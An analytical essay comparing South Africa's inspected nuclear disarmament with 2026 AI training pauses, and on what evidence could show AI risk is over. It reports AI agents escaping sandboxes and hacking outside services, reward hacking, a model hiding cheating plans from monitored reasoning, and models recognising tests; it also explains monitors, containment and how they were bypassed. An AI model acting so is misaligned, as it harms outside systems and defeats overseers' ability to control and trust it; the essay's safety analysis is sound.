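South Africa ended its nuclear weapons programme in a way that outsiders could check. It had built six bombs, and the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. Its government stopped production in November 1989, and in February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to take the bombs apart. By 6 September 1991 they had melted down the bombs' highly enriched uranium and returned all of it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. Ten days later an agreement came into force that opened the country's nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use such material only for peaceful purposes.

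IAEA inspectors did not know about South Africa's nuclear bombs when the agency reported in *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) that it had found "no evidence" that the country's list of nuclear material was incomplete. Six months later, on 24 March 1993, de Klerk told parliament about the weapons. The IAEA's finding was still correct, because the uranium from the bombs was on the list as ordinary stock. Inspectors had also visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert in 1992 and correctly found no evidence of a bomb test. South Africa never carried out a test there, but the army had two deep shafts ready for one.

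After de Klerk's announcement, the inspectors returned with weapons experts. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes what they checked:

- **Uranium.** They compared the records of the Atomic Energy Corporation, which made the uranium, with those of Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the bombs. They concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had come back.
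- **Bomb parts.** They matched the identification numbers on surviving parts against the logbooks for each weapon and the handwritten lists that workers had made while dismantling them.
- **Buildings.** They visited every site they asked to see, including storage vaults, workshops and an abandoned coal mine that had once held the first bomb.
- **Test shafts.** They watched workers fill the shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete.

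The IAEA also needed a standard for when something counted as destroyed. For bomb parts, one test was that restoring the item would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. It applied a similar test to the shafts. The IAEA could meet this standard without proving that South Africa would never build a bomb again, which no inspector could do.

### Balancing the uranium accounts

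It was harder to show that South Africa had not kept some uranium back. Inspectors can confirm that a list is correct by weighing and sampling what is on it, but to confirm that it is complete, they have to rule out unlisted material. The IAEA tried to do this by working out how much uranium South Africa could have made.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. An enrichment plant splits it into a small amount of enriched uranium and a large amount of depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than it started with. No atoms disappear, so

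uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

If the amount fed in is larger than everything on the right, some enriched uranium may be missing. In 1992 the accounts for South Africa's two enrichment plants did not balance. One likely reason was that the staff had measured the depleted uranium carelessly because it was worth little. If a plant had produced 100 tonnes of depleted uranium and its staff had overstated the share of uranium-235 by 0.05 percentage points, the accounts would be wrong by 50 kg of uranium-235. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each South African bomb contained 50 to 60 kg of highly enriched uranium.

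The IAEA's team returned four times and went through many thousands of operating records for the smaller plant, which had made the uranium for the bombs. The team found that shutdowns and chemical losses peculiar to the plant's unusual design explained much of the gap. Separately, it estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced and got a figure consistent with what South Africa had declared. Together, the two methods gave better evidence than either alone, though both relied on many of the same South African records.

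The IAEA therefore concluded only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the accounts balanced. Several gaps remained:

- The accounts for the larger plant, which made fuel for power stations, still did not balance in September 1993.
- South Africa kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into its weapons programme.
- It refused to show the shipping papers for some imported uranium, to protect its suppliers.
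- Officials destroyed most of the secret weapons documents in the week before de Klerk's announcement.

The destroyed documents illustrate a problem any disarmament would face. A bomb design is dangerous for as long as it exists, so a government serious about disarming should destroy it, but the same papers could help inspectors confirm how many bombs there were. The IAEA itself recommended keeping the remaining archive for three months and then destroying it. South Africa also kept its total stock of highly enriched uranium secret. Cochran, a physicist at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, made his own estimate and argued that outsiders needed to understand thoroughly why the accounts had not balanced.

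More inspections could reduce this doubt but never remove it, because a few dozen kilograms of uranium would fit in a cupboard. People accepted the verdict partly because South Africa let inspectors go where they asked and gave them a standing invitation to return, and partly because it had little reason left to want a bomb, with the Cold War over and apartheid ending. The same accounts would have been much less convincing from a government that obstructed inspectors and still had powerful enemies.

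### Tension and capability

The thaw of 1991 mostly reduced the reasons for using nuclear weapons, while South Africa gave up its bombs. The difference matters because a fall in tension can reverse as soon as a government changes its mind, but a government that has dismantled its weapons has to rebuild them first. The times below are rough:

| What was given up | What it would take to reverse |
|---|---|
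| Aiming missiles at each other | Minutes |
| Keeping bombers on alert | Hours or days |
| Warheads moved from missiles into storage | Weeks for some weapons, years for others |
| A whole class of missiles, under the INF Treaty | The United States tested a new one 16 days after the treaty ended, though deploying many takes years |
| South Africa's bombs | Probably months or years, and the country would have to evade or expel inspectors |

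The INF Treaty shows the risk of relying on destruction alone. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles but kept the engineers, the factories and similar ship-launched missiles. South Africa would take longer to rearm because it lost more. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa*, it no longer has any enrichment plants.

South Africa still has between 100 and 1,000 kg of highly enriched uranium. If that is suitable for weapons, even 100 kg would be enough for a bomb. The government told parliament, in a reply posted on the People's Assembly website, that the IAEA monitors the material remotely around the clock and sends inspectors, sometimes without warning. So South Africa still has some means of making a bomb, but its neighbours would probably find out before it had one.

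A fall in tension is still worth having. Suppose the annual chance of nuclear war would have been 1% if the Cold War had continued, and that it fell to 0.1%. Over the 35 years since 1991, the total risk would have been about 3% instead of 30%. Governments mistakenly treated those safer years as permanent and let the treaties lapse. Weapons are easiest to dismantle when tension is low, because governments trust each other most then, but that is also when voters see the least need for it. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*, reports that Trump has said that once a country has nuclear weapons, "it's very hard not to have them".

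Deterrence between AI powers would leave everyone able to build a dangerous system, so it would last only as long as the fear of retaliation. MIRI's proposed halt would go further, but it would keep the chips under guard instead of scrapping them. Inspectors could count chips much as the IAEA counted uranium, but they could not be sure they had found every copy of a trained AI model. A laboratory could copy a model in a few hours before handing over the only declared version, and the copying would not use up any material that an inspector could weigh.

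## The 2026 training pauses: what was shown before work resumed

IAEA inspectors checked South Africa's records and storage vaults before accepting that its nuclear bombs were gone, but the AI companies that paused work in 2026 mostly decided for themselves when to resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had accessed real computer systems without permission.

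Both companies stopped some work and later restarted most of it. Each restart was in effect a declaration that a danger had passed, or at least that the company had it under control. Much of the work was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Each practice task, with its scoring, is called an environment.

| Company | What it stopped | When | What it restarted |
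|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month from April | Flawed environments, once staff had repaired and re-certified them |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July attack | Smaller-scale work, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The run itself, though some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
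| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | August | All of them by 31 August |
| Anthropic | RL in its riskier environments | Several weeks in the summer | Most of it by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use |

### OpenAI's test changed in August

OpenAI's two-week pause was already over when the company announced it on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company was keeping its largest run on hold until it could "establish more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), from 1 September, explains the restart differently, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. Evidence of alignment concerns what a model is inclined to do, while a secure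 training environment limits what it can do regardless of its inclinations. OpenAI published evidence of both alignment and security but did not explain how much of either it had needed.

As part of its security requirements, OpenAI more strictly isolated programs written by its models and tried to arrange its networks so that a single break-in would not give access to the internet. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. If a serious breach seems likely, the system calls staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which gives a rough measure of this part of the "safety tax". The company cleared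 its paused projects one at a time and gave priority to safety research.

The evidence of alignment came from tests of Astra, the model that OpenAI was about to release. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never did. That is a large improvement, although a model may recognise such a test and behave differently. The tests could also miss rare failures. If there were 100 tests, a model that cheated 2% of the time would have a 13% chance of passing them all. The paused training run was for future versions of Astra, which nobody could test yet.

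OpenAI's leaders judged whether the evidence was good enough. Under the company's main safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI was rewriting the framework while deciding whether it had met the existing version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was already under way by 18 August.

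### Anthropic restarted in pieces

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company cleared its work to restart by category. It resumed its own hacking tests after building a detector that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved the riskiest tests into stronger isolation and searched the records of recent tests. The search found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run. It did find that models had exploited several mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes, which Anthropic was still correcting when it resumed the tests.

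Outside organisations could test unreleased models again under new practices. Testers should cut off internet access by default, let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and tell it what is off limits. Training in the riskier environments could not resume without a similar detector. On 31 August, some of these environments still needed review by a person, and others needed a better version of the detector.

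Anthropic resumed work before it fully understood what had gone wrong. It suspected that the models had convinced themselves that real systems were simulated, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a task. It had not established whether they knew they were on the real internet or had knowingly ignored the signs. Resuming was defensible because better containment helps whatever the explanation, but containment gives little reason to expect the next model to behave better.

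The company had applied a stricter test in the spring. It was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and a model could score highly in some of them by cheating. In April it froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and returned them to use only after repairs. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, and flawed environments stayed in use too long.

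Anthropic suspects that flaws in training environments contributed to the incidents. To see what such flaws could do, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while the company's ordinary models did nothing as severe. This is good evidence that checking environments matters, but it doesn't show how much harm the few flawed ones that slip through are doing, because the experiment trained one model on 80 of them.

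Also in the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not include the criteria in its account. It concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, where the incidents it disclosed in July had happened. The polio programme made a similar mistake when it met its conditions for switching vaccines but not those for stopping an outbreak afterwards.

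### The September breach

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its training run, a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, which the new network rules were supposed to prevent. OpenAI described it only as a research model, so it is unclear whether it came from the restarted run. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

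OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. A month earlier OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it did stay within such limits. The tests caught the problem before release, but the result also shows that good evidence about one version of a model can be a poor guide to the next. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company was still holding the newer model back.

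Training resumed on 1 October under safeguards that relied more on containment than on the model's good behaviour. The training environments no longer have access to the live internet. OpenAI also red-teamed them by having teams of its strongest AI agents try to break out. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. OpenAI had also red-teamed its research environments during the first pause, but that did not prevent the September breach.

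One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Even a careful company can depend on software like this without knowing it is unsafe.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's conclusion that its agents had found no way to get online that was both easy to use and hidden from the company's monitors. This leaves open routes that were hard to use or that the monitors would notice. The conclusion also covers only what the agents could find in September, while the training was meant to produce more capable ones. Like the biologists who lifted most of their own ban in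 1975, OpenAI went ahead because it thought it could contain the danger.

The October judgement seems to have lasted longer than the August one, since no further breach appears to have become public by early December. On 9 November OpenAI also introduced Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

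### Safety cases

On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI suggested a more formal way to make such decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers use them to justify building a system as well as releasing it.

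The writer of a safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For a training run, the main claim might be that no model will harm anyone outside the company. OpenAI's guidelines suggest three supports for it:

- **Alignment.** The model won't try to get out. Developers should avoid rewarding it for cheating, and should track how often it recognises that it is being tested. Above a set level, the run should not go on.
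- **Containment.** If it tries, it will fail. Developers should keep attacking their own sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the current training run, so that the attackers are about as capable as the system they want to contain.
- **Monitoring.** If it gets out, someone will stop it in time. An automatic system should be able to pause the run, and the records should be tamper-proof, so that agents can't cover their tracks.

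These details come from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

With three layers, the argument can look stronger than it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance each that a model tries to escape during a run, that the sandbox fails to hold it, and that the monitors miss the escape. If these are independent, the chance that all three safeguards fail is one in 1,000. But a model able to defeat the sandbox may also be good at hiding. If the monitors would miss such a model half the time, the chance rises to one in 200. A good safety case would need evidence about how the failures are connected, especially since the first two safeguards failed together in the September breach.

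OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of ability brings complications that nobody predicted. The guidelines cover only RL training, not the later stage when OpenAI's own staff use a model and it can reach more of the internet and the company's code.

By 18 November OpenAI described safety cases as part of its process, with a safety review before each stage. The Safety Advisory Group may take up the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear power station has to satisfy a government regulator with its safety case. No regulator had that role when OpenAI restarted its training, so the company both wrote its safety case and decided whether it was convincing.

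### What outsiders could check

OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had restarted 22 days earlier, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. Such a delay matters little if a company pauses for its own reasons. But if several companies had agreed to pause together, a rival that kept to the agreement would have been falling behind for three weeks without knowing it.

Outside experts did get some access. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that OpenAI had already published a review of the July attack, conducted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, while Anthropic was still planning a review of its own incidents. Such a review can establish what went wrong, but somebody also has to check the repairs. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses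 in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI's best public evidence that its new monitoring works is a replay of the July attack. Given the recorded activity, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. But the designers already knew what this attack looked like, and a new one might look different. An outside group could make the test harder by writing attacks the designers had not seen.

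The gap in checking also affects victims. OpenAI has reviewed its own records and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An organisation that the review missed might never find out.

Anthropic wrote in August that it wanted the whole industry to adopt a way of pacing development that others could verify. The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November doesn't yet meet that standard, since Anthropic itself will decide in January whether its security has improved enough to begin training.

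## What evidence could show that the AI risk period is over

OpenAI and Anthropic only had to decide whether particular kinds of work could restart. Declaring the whole acute risk period over would be a much larger claim, and the most obvious argument for it would be that years had passed without anything terrible happening.

### What quiet years prove

Suppose that n years go by without a catastrophe, and that the annual risk h was the same in each of them. The chance of such a record is (1 − h)^n. Statisticians often rule out any value of h that would have made the record less than 5% likely, which leaves an upper bound of

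h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Quiet years | Highest annual risk compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 35 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true risk may be far below the bound, but nobody can tell from a short record. If the danger lies in launching a superintelligence, the quiet years before anyone can build one are not evidence about whether a launch would be safe. If governments enforced a halt throughout the quiet years, the record is evidence only about the risk under the halt, and is not a reason to lift it.

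*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how to show that software is reliable enough when many lives depend on it. The most commonly quoted standard, for airliners, was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. If someone begins with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. Even odds of a billion more hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, ten years of advanced AI without a catastrophe would give even odds of another ten and about a 9% chance of another century.

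A short test can support a claim of high reliability if there were already good reasons to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, after testing it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

AI is harder to judge than an aircraft computer because it keeps changing. Engineers who repair a fault may introduce a new one, and they can only be confident that they haven't by running the repaired program for a long time. A new generation of AI is a much bigger change than a repair. A developer's record of safe products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If all n earlier products were safe, someone with no other information should expect the next to be safe with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after ten safe generations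 there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh is unsafe.

### Two possible worlds

The upper bound treats every level of risk alike, but people usually have some opinion about which levels are plausible. A Bayesian calculation starts from such an opinion and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose that the world is either dangerous, with a 5% annual risk of catastrophe, or safe, with a 0.01% annual risk, and that the two are equally likely. After n quiet years,

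chance that the world is dangerous = 0.95^n / (0.95^n + 0.9999^n)

| Quiet years | Chance that the world is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 90 | 1% |

Five quiet years are weak evidence that the danger is over, because they have a 77% chance of occurring even if the world is dangerous. Someone who began 90% sure that the world was dangerous would still be 87% sure afterward.

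Years without a catastrophe quickly count against more extreme predictions. If we start with a 50% chance of being in a dangerous world, where the annual risk of catastrophe is 50%, five years without one would cut that chance to 3%. So someone who predicted almost certain doom soon after some milestone should change their mind if doom doesn't come, while someone who predicted a 5% annual risk has very little reason to.

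### Whether survival is evidence at all

Some people think that humanity's survival so far shouldn't lower our estimate of the risk even slightly. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be around to record it, so anyone who looks back at history will find that humanity survived. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people therefore underestimate the risk of disasters that could have prevented their own existence.

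Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity a 10% chance of surviving. Imagine 20 planets like Earth. Ten have the eruption, and people survive on one of those. That leaves 11 inhabited planets, one of which has an eruption in its past. People on those 11 planets would put the chance of an eruption at one in eleven, when it was really one in two, or 5.5 times as high.

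If an event would certainly kill everyone, the error in estimating its probability from the past has no limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They use this against the physicists Hut and Rees, who argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions on the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying either. If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would leave the chance of the dangerous world at 50% however many quiet years went by. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural disasters, and noted that people can learn little from the distant past about the dangers they create themselves.

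Their main critic, the philosopher Teruji Thomas, agrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that a world that has survived has probably had fewer eruptions than one would expect from the underlying chance. But he argues that survival is also evidence that the chance is low, and that the two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a fair guide to the true one, as it is with repeated coin tosses.

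Thomas argues that the Earth's survival is the same evidence for people on Earth as for outside observers. Imagine a woman on Mars, where there is no danger, who studies the Earth's history. She could have seen the Earth destroyed, so its survival is evidence for her that eruptions are rare. A man on Earth knows the same history. The only other thing he knows is that he is the one on Earth, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so he should reach the same conclusion.

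This seems right, although Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute his assumption that ordinary reasoning about chances doesn't depend on how many people end up existing. For AI, the dispute matters little in the near term. After five quiet years, the chance of the dangerous world is 44% on his view and 50% on the other. The gap becomes large only after decades, and at 50 years the chances are 7% and 50%. The problem also doesn't arise for every existential catastrophe, because people who had permanently lost control to AI might still be alive to notice.

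### Evidence about the danger itself

Evidence that a danger has gone is strong if it would be unlikely to turn up while the danger remained. Years without a disaster fail this test, but people can look for evidence that passes. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) distinguishes evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it has no faults. The second kind doesn't require centuries of observation. For AI, it would be evidence that nobody can build a dangerous system, or that existing systems do not aim to do harm.

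| Evidence | Reassuring result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors able to build a dangerous system | Very few, and all of them known | Cheaper computing and better methods add more every year |
| Inspections of computing power | Owners have declared every large cluster, and each does what they report | Some clusters stay hidden, and some research needs few chips |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model | Researchers find no hidden goals, using methods that do find planted ones | The methods may miss a goal that nobody thought of planting |
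| Rate of serious incidents | It falls while people use AI more | Fewer people may be looking for incidents or reporting them |
| Tests of defences | Defenders stop realistic attacks | Real attackers may be cleverer than the testers |

Direct evidence, such as inspections, can work much faster. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some country has a secret project, and that inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding it each year. If they find nothing for five years, the chance that the project exists falls to 0.8%. But inspectors who miss a project once may keep missing it for the same reason. If one project in ten is hidden so well that they would never find it, the chance is still 3% after five years and never falls below 2.4%. The IAEA's accounts of South Africa's uranium had a similar limit because they relied on the country's own records.

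Governments can measure how good their inspectors are by hiding clusters of chips and counting how many the inspectors find. The 3/n rule applies here as it does to quiet years, but a government can run 100 drills in a year or two. If inspectors found ten out of ten hidden clusters, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. If they found 100 out of 100, the upper limit would be about 3%. Researchers could test interpretability in the same way, by training hidden goals into models and asking colleagues who don't know the goals to find them.

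Incidents short of catastrophe are also much more frequent than catastrophes. Suppose serious breaches, such as an AI system escaping its sandbox, happen twice a year on average in the dangerous world and once every five years in the safe world. A year without a breach would cut the probability that we are in the dangerous world from 50% to about 14%, and a second to about 3%. This inference holds only if somebody would have noticed a breach. Anthropic learned of its three breaches only when it went back over old tests, so its clean record until then had been very weak evidence of safety.

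A falling incident rate can also make an AI system look safer than it is, because engineers find and fix the most common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a military-style command and control system, in which total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. An AI developer could therefore remove every fault that had caused trouble and still have many left.

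Scott Alexander hopes that researchers will one day prove mathematically that an AI system is aligned. Littlewood and Strigini warn that proofs can contain mistakes, and that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. It is much harder to describe formally what it means for an AI system not to harm humanity than what a lift controller should do.

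Combining several kinds of evidence helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini found that a program's success in testing and its team's good record together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Even when separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs tend to fail on the same cases, partly because some cases are hard for everybody.

### Models that know they are being tested

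Unlike aircraft software, an AI model may behave differently when someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project by LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the most advanced language models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Researchers have also found signs of test awareness inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In all six, when given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, a probe at the best layer picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also cites evidence that larger models are more aware of being tested, so the problem will probably grow.

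*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model mentioned too often that it might be in a test. The evaluator could be cautious only because the model stated its suspicion. A model that had the same suspicion but didn't state it might have received a favorable assessment.

Future models may well reveal less about their intentions. Developers often check what a model intends by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever this reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and the model learned to keep cheating without writing the plan down. That year, researchers from several leading laboratories also warned that changes in training could make such reasoning unreadable or remove it.

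Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or treacherous, a safe model always passes, and a treacherous one passes 10% of the time when it doesn't know about the test. A pass then cuts the chance of treachery from 50% to 9%. If a treacherous model instead recognises the test 80% of the time, and always passes when it does, it passes 82% of the time overall. A pass then cuts the chance of treachery only to 45%, which is about as much as people learn from five quiet years. Ten such tests would cut it to 12% if the model had to recognise each one separately. If the same clue gave them all away, the other nine would add almost no evidence.

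Evaluators can try to make their tests harder for models to recognise. Li and colleagues built their tool to measure how easily models recognise each test, so that evaluators could discard the most obvious ones or give them less weight. Evaluators could also rely more on records of a model's ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, though these records show little about what the model would do with much more power. The safest evidence doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as evidence of whether it could get out of its data centre if it tried.

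### Declaring too early and too late

Since the evidence will never be conclusive, somebody will have to decide how much doubt to accept. A premature declaration would lead governments to withdraw safeguards and funders to spend their money elsewhere. It would also end much of the monitoring that could reveal the mistake. A late declaration would prolong emergency powers over chips, research and perhaps private life, and delay any benefits of more advanced AI.

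Let E be the cost of declaring too early, L the cost of declaring too late, and p the chance that the danger remains. A declaration has an expected cost of p × E, and waiting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. It is better to declare if

p × E < (1 − p) × L, which means p < L / (E + L)

If E is 99 times L, people should declare the danger over only when they are at least 99% sure. The last column shows how long that would take if they had nothing to go on but quiet years, in the example of the two worlds:

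| E compared with L | Declare if the chance of danger is below | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 1 |
| 9 times | 10% | 43 |
| 99 times | 1% | 90 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 135 |

The rule doesn't set the values of E and L. Someone who cares about all future generations will think extinction is vastly worse than a few wasted years, so their threshold will be tiny. Caplan, who fears a permanent tyranny more than he fears AI, would set L much higher. So would someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, because people would die during the delay.

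E is also smaller than the harm from the catastrophe itself, because it counts only the extra harm from withdrawing the safeguards by mistake. That extra harm is small if the safeguards never did much good, but it may be catastrophic if they were the only thing preventing a disaster.

A threshold of 1% also requires more precision than anyone has. At such low levels, the quality of the argument matters more than the number it produces. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that if they had to rewrite their original paper, they would put much more emphasis on doubts about the argument itself. Suppose experts conclude there is a 0.1% chance that the danger remains, but there is a 5% chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, in which case the true figure is 20%. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, which is above the threshold.

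### Who could make the declaration

People who decide whether the risk period is over will naturally weigh the costs that fall on themselves. If the right threshold for the world is a 1% risk of catastrophe, a company that bore the whole cost of waiting but only a hundredth of the cost of a catastrophe would do best for itself with a threshold of about 50%. This is a reason not to leave the decision to the developers, who judged their own evidence when they restarted training in 2026. Inspectors would have the opposite bias, since they would lose their jobs and powers when the danger ended.

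Governments bear more of both harms, but a leader who faces an election or a rival power may care mostly about the next few years. An AI system may one day understand the evidence better than any person, but its judgment would be useful only if people already had good reason to trust it, which is much of what they would be trying to establish.

One solution is for a commission of outsiders, chosen partly for their scepticism as some were in the smallpox campaign, to estimate the chance that the danger remains. Elected politicians could decide how low that chance must be to declare the period over, before they know whether the estimate will meet their threshold. Littlewood and Strigini recommend something similar for software that nobody can prove safe enough. They suggest that society can openly accept a less demanding standard for a while, as a political decision about how much risk is tolerable,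 rather than overstate the technical evidence.

If several bodies have to judge, the voting rule matters as well. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10% chance of making a mistake in either direction, independently of the others:

| Bodies that must agree | Chance of declaring while the danger remains | Chance of failing to declare once it is over |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
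| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule does well on both counts, while requiring unanimity makes sense only if E is enormous compared with L. But if the five bodies rely on the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and no voting rule will help much.

### One declaration or several

The threshold rule applies to each safeguard separately, so different safeguards can be lifted at different levels of risk. A public register of large data centres imposes so little burden that it would be worth keeping even if the chance of danger were one in 10,000. A ban on publishing research is much more burdensome, and a government might reasonably lift it while the chance was still several per cent. The NIH similarly relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA in steps. Relaxing safeguards in steps also makes mistakes easier to trace, because if incidents rise after one change, officials know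 which change to suspect. A single declaration, however, is easy to understand and makes it harder for officials to keep emergency powers out of habit.

If a government removes safeguards in many small steps, nobody may ever consider their combined effect. Each step might add only a little danger, but the government could end up with no safeguards without having decided that the acute risk period was over. It could avoid this by listing the steps beforehand and setting a limit on the total risk it would accept.

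A government can justifiably declare the period over on weaker evidence if it can quickly reverse the declaration, because a mistake would then do less harm. Suppose the danger remains, and withdrawing the safeguards raises the annual risk of catastrophe from 0.5% to 5%. If officials take five years to notice and restore the safeguards, the mistake adds about 20 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If they take one year, it adds 4.5 points. If the five-year mistake is 99 times as harmful as a needless delay, the one-year mistake is about 22 times as harmful. The highest acceptable chance that the danger remains then rises from 1% to about 4%.

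Declaring the risk period over depends on keeping the means to reverse the decision. Somebody has to keep monitoring for incidents, and inspectors have to stay in practice, or the government will be unprepared if the danger returns, as the polio programme was when its vaccine stocks ran low. It would help to name in advance the events that would automatically restore the safeguards, because few politicians like to admit they were wrong.

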